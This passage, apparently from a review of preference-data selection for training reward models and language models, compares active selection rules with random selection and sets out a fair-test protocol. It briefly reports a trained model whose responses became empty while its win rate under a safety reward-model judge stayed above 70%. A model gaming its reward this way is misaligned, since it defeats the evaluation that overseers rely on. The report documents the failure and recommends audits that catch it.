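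For reward models, InfoMax and random selection differ by 0.019, just under the threshold. On three other sets of prompts, InfoMax was ahead by 0.021 on one and 0.031 on another, but behind by 0.054 on the third, so neither method is clearly better.

The advantage of the large-gap rules for reward models is also uncertain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection and training with five seeds, the reward-model gains averaged 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the single random run. The repeats may have used settings tuned for the language model, which could explain part of the drop. But tuning can inflate the original scores, and Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule, while random selection has no such settings. Even if all 12 combinations were equally good, the best of 12 runs would on average score about 1.6 standard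 deviations too high. For DRTS this is 0.041, more than its original lead of 0.034.

For the language model, by contrast, the advantage persisted in the repeats. Gains averaged 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, with a standard deviation of 0.006, both more than twice random selection's 0.046. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

That advantage depends on the training method, though. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced direct preference optimization with SimPO, a related method, random selection gained 0.166, DRTS gained 0.181 and DeltaUCB gained 0.175. Random selection with SimPO did better than DRTS with direct preference optimization, but it needed a large dataset.

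The gain also depends on having bad responses to choose from. DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models in the pool, 0.090 with five large and five small models, and only 0.017 with the 15 largest. DeltaQwen always pairs the same large model with the same small one and assumes that the large one is better. It gained the most, without any labels or uncertainty estimates, but it was much worse for reward models and fell behind random selection with both alternative training methods. The experiment did not test a fixed rule that pairs a randomly chosen large model with a randomly chosen small one. Such a rule would keep most of the variety and quality gap, so comparing DRTS with it would show how much the uncertainty estimates add.

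### Random selection in online training

Oh and colleagues tested active selection with a less varied pool, in which all the candidate responses come from the language model in training. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three random seeds. Their active rule keeps the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain, then picks the response pairs with the largest estimated reward gap among them. It uses no confidence set and doesn't favor near-ties.

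After training, a judge compared each model's responses with those of its starting version. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six that used a GPT-5 model as the judge. On harmlessness, for example, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66% after active selection. On general instructions with GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model won 55% after random selection and 49% after active selection, so active selection did not improve on the starting model.

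The negative result may be specific to this rule. Lin and colleagues tested a version of the earlier method that inspired it, and found that it did well on one model but worse than random selection on Llama-2. They suggest that large estimated gaps are useful early, when many of the estimates are wrong and the labels correct them, but that later the rule mostly picks pairs the model already ranks correctly. Oh and colleagues also list using a single active rule as a limitation.

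The experiments did show one possible benefit. Gemma-2B, which the researchers considered the weakest model, sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs for harmlessness. With one judge, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Three runs would give these figures if accuracy barely changed in two and fell by about 28 points in the third. Active selection avoided such a collapse on that task, but some actively trained models collapsed when trained on general instructions. Across all combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of 27 with random selection and in three of 27 with active selection. This is weak evidence that active selection protects against collapse, since each average may reflect a single bad run.

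Win rates alone would not have shown these failures. In one run with a safety reward model as the judge, Gemma-2B's responses got shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate was still above 70%.

Each cycle of choosing and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. This factor of 20 matters when a reward model supplies labels almost instantly. If people were labelling each batch, three more minutes of computing would be a reasonable trade for more useful labels, but in these experiments the labels chosen by active selection were no more useful than random ones.

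### Why some rules seek near-ties and others large gaps

The advice from these studies conflicts less than it seems to, because the rules serve different purposes. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, so they use most of the budget on near-ties. They report that their rules outperformed existing methods on real preference data, both in reward-model accuracy and in picking the best of several responses.

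Shen, Sun and Ton want accurate weights for the reward model's features, and they recommend moderate gaps for the same reason that applies to measuring the temperature. If two responses differ in a single feature, an answer gives the most information about that feature's weight when the gap is about 2.4. It gives about seven times as much information there as at a gap of 0.5, and about five times as much as at a gap of 6.

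One of the rules that Shen, Sun and Ton tested selects the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 50%. It did worse than D-optimal design, but it keeps selecting pairs that are already confirmed ties. Zhao and Jun's rule stops selecting a pair once its confidence interval is narrow, so this result isn't evidence against their rule.

Training a language model directly on the pairs is a different task. Training on each label raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, then at a gap of 0.2, labels favouring the better response outnumber those favouring the worse one by about 10 in every 100. At a gap of 3, the margin is about 90. Learning the larger difference can also improve the model more. Label noise can't fully explain Melikidze and colleagues' results, because their judge scores responses consistently.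 Even with consistent labels, though, training on two excellent responses teaches the model to avoid one that is almost as good as the winner.

A developer who needs both a reward model and training pairs may therefore want two selection rules. If labels are scarce, DeltaUCB or DRTS is a reasonable choice for the training pairs, as long as the pool includes some poor responses. For the reward model, D-optimal design on good features has better support. I don't expect one dataset to be best for both.

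### Human labels and laboratory practice

Researchers can run large experiments cheaply with an automatic labeller, but these experiments miss several problems that arise with human labellers. If a classifier or reward model always prefers the higher-scoring response, one answer is enough to settle a near-tie, whereas settling it with people might take hundreds of answers. People can also get tired or skip hard comparisons. Experiments with this kind of automatic labeller can therefore exaggerate the value of asking about near-ties.

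The labeller may also have different preferences from the people it replaces. Melikidze and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time on one benchmark. Some of the disagreement probably comes from inconsistent human answers, but there is enough of it that a rule that does well with the judge could do badly with people.

Most available accounts of laboratory practice are second-hand. Das and colleagues report that most developers pick prompts uniformly at random, citing work on summarisation from 2020 and on following instructions from 2022. Melikidze and colleagues describe more recent models with published recipes. For Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, several models answered each prompt, a judge scored or ranked the responses, and a fixed rule selected a pair from them. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, developers instead paired a response from a large model with one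 from a small model in the same family, without using a judge.

So these developers select their training pairs, and the last two seek a large difference in quality. But they apply the same rule to every prompt, however uncertain the reward is. Neither account covers what companies that keep their training methods private do now.

### A fair test

A developer can test active selection on their own task as follows:

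1. Decide what the labels are for, and choose the measure of success before collecting any.
2. Give every rule the same pool of prompts and responses. Include random selection and a cheap fixed rule, such as pairing a random large model with a random small one, and allow each the same number of attempts at tuning the final training.
3. Spend the same total amount on each rule, counting the cost of generating responses, choosing pairs, labelling and retraining.
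4. Repeat the whole process with several seeds, including the selection of pairs.
5. Have people label the selected pairs, and have other people judge the final results on randomly drawn prompts.

If active selection adds a fifth to the cost of each label, a comparison at equal cost should give the random arm 1,200 labels for every 1,000 in the active arm. The result can also depend on whether the labels come from people or an automatic judge. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating all 30 responses to every prompt took 600 GPU hours and that the selection loop took 32. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, which would take about 40 hours. If 10,000 active pairs replace 60,000 random ones, generating and selecting them takes about 105 hours. The extra 65 hours save 50,000 labels, which is well worth it if people provide them. But the judge could label all 60,000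 random pairs in about 40 hours, so the random dataset would take 80 hours in total and the active one about 112, excluding the final training.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary. Detecting a true difference of 0.02 in the reward-model score with 80% probability takes about five runs per rule if the standard deviation is 0.011, as it was for DeltaUCB, and about 25 if it is 0.025, as it was for DRTS. Repeating only the final training takes less compute but omits the variation from choosing different pairs.

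For the human audit, people should compare responses from the two final models in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. If one model truly wins 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 55%, it takes about 800, or more if each person judges many pairs. The developer should also run capability benchmarks and read a sample of the responses, which would have caught the empty responses in Oh and colleagues' experiment.
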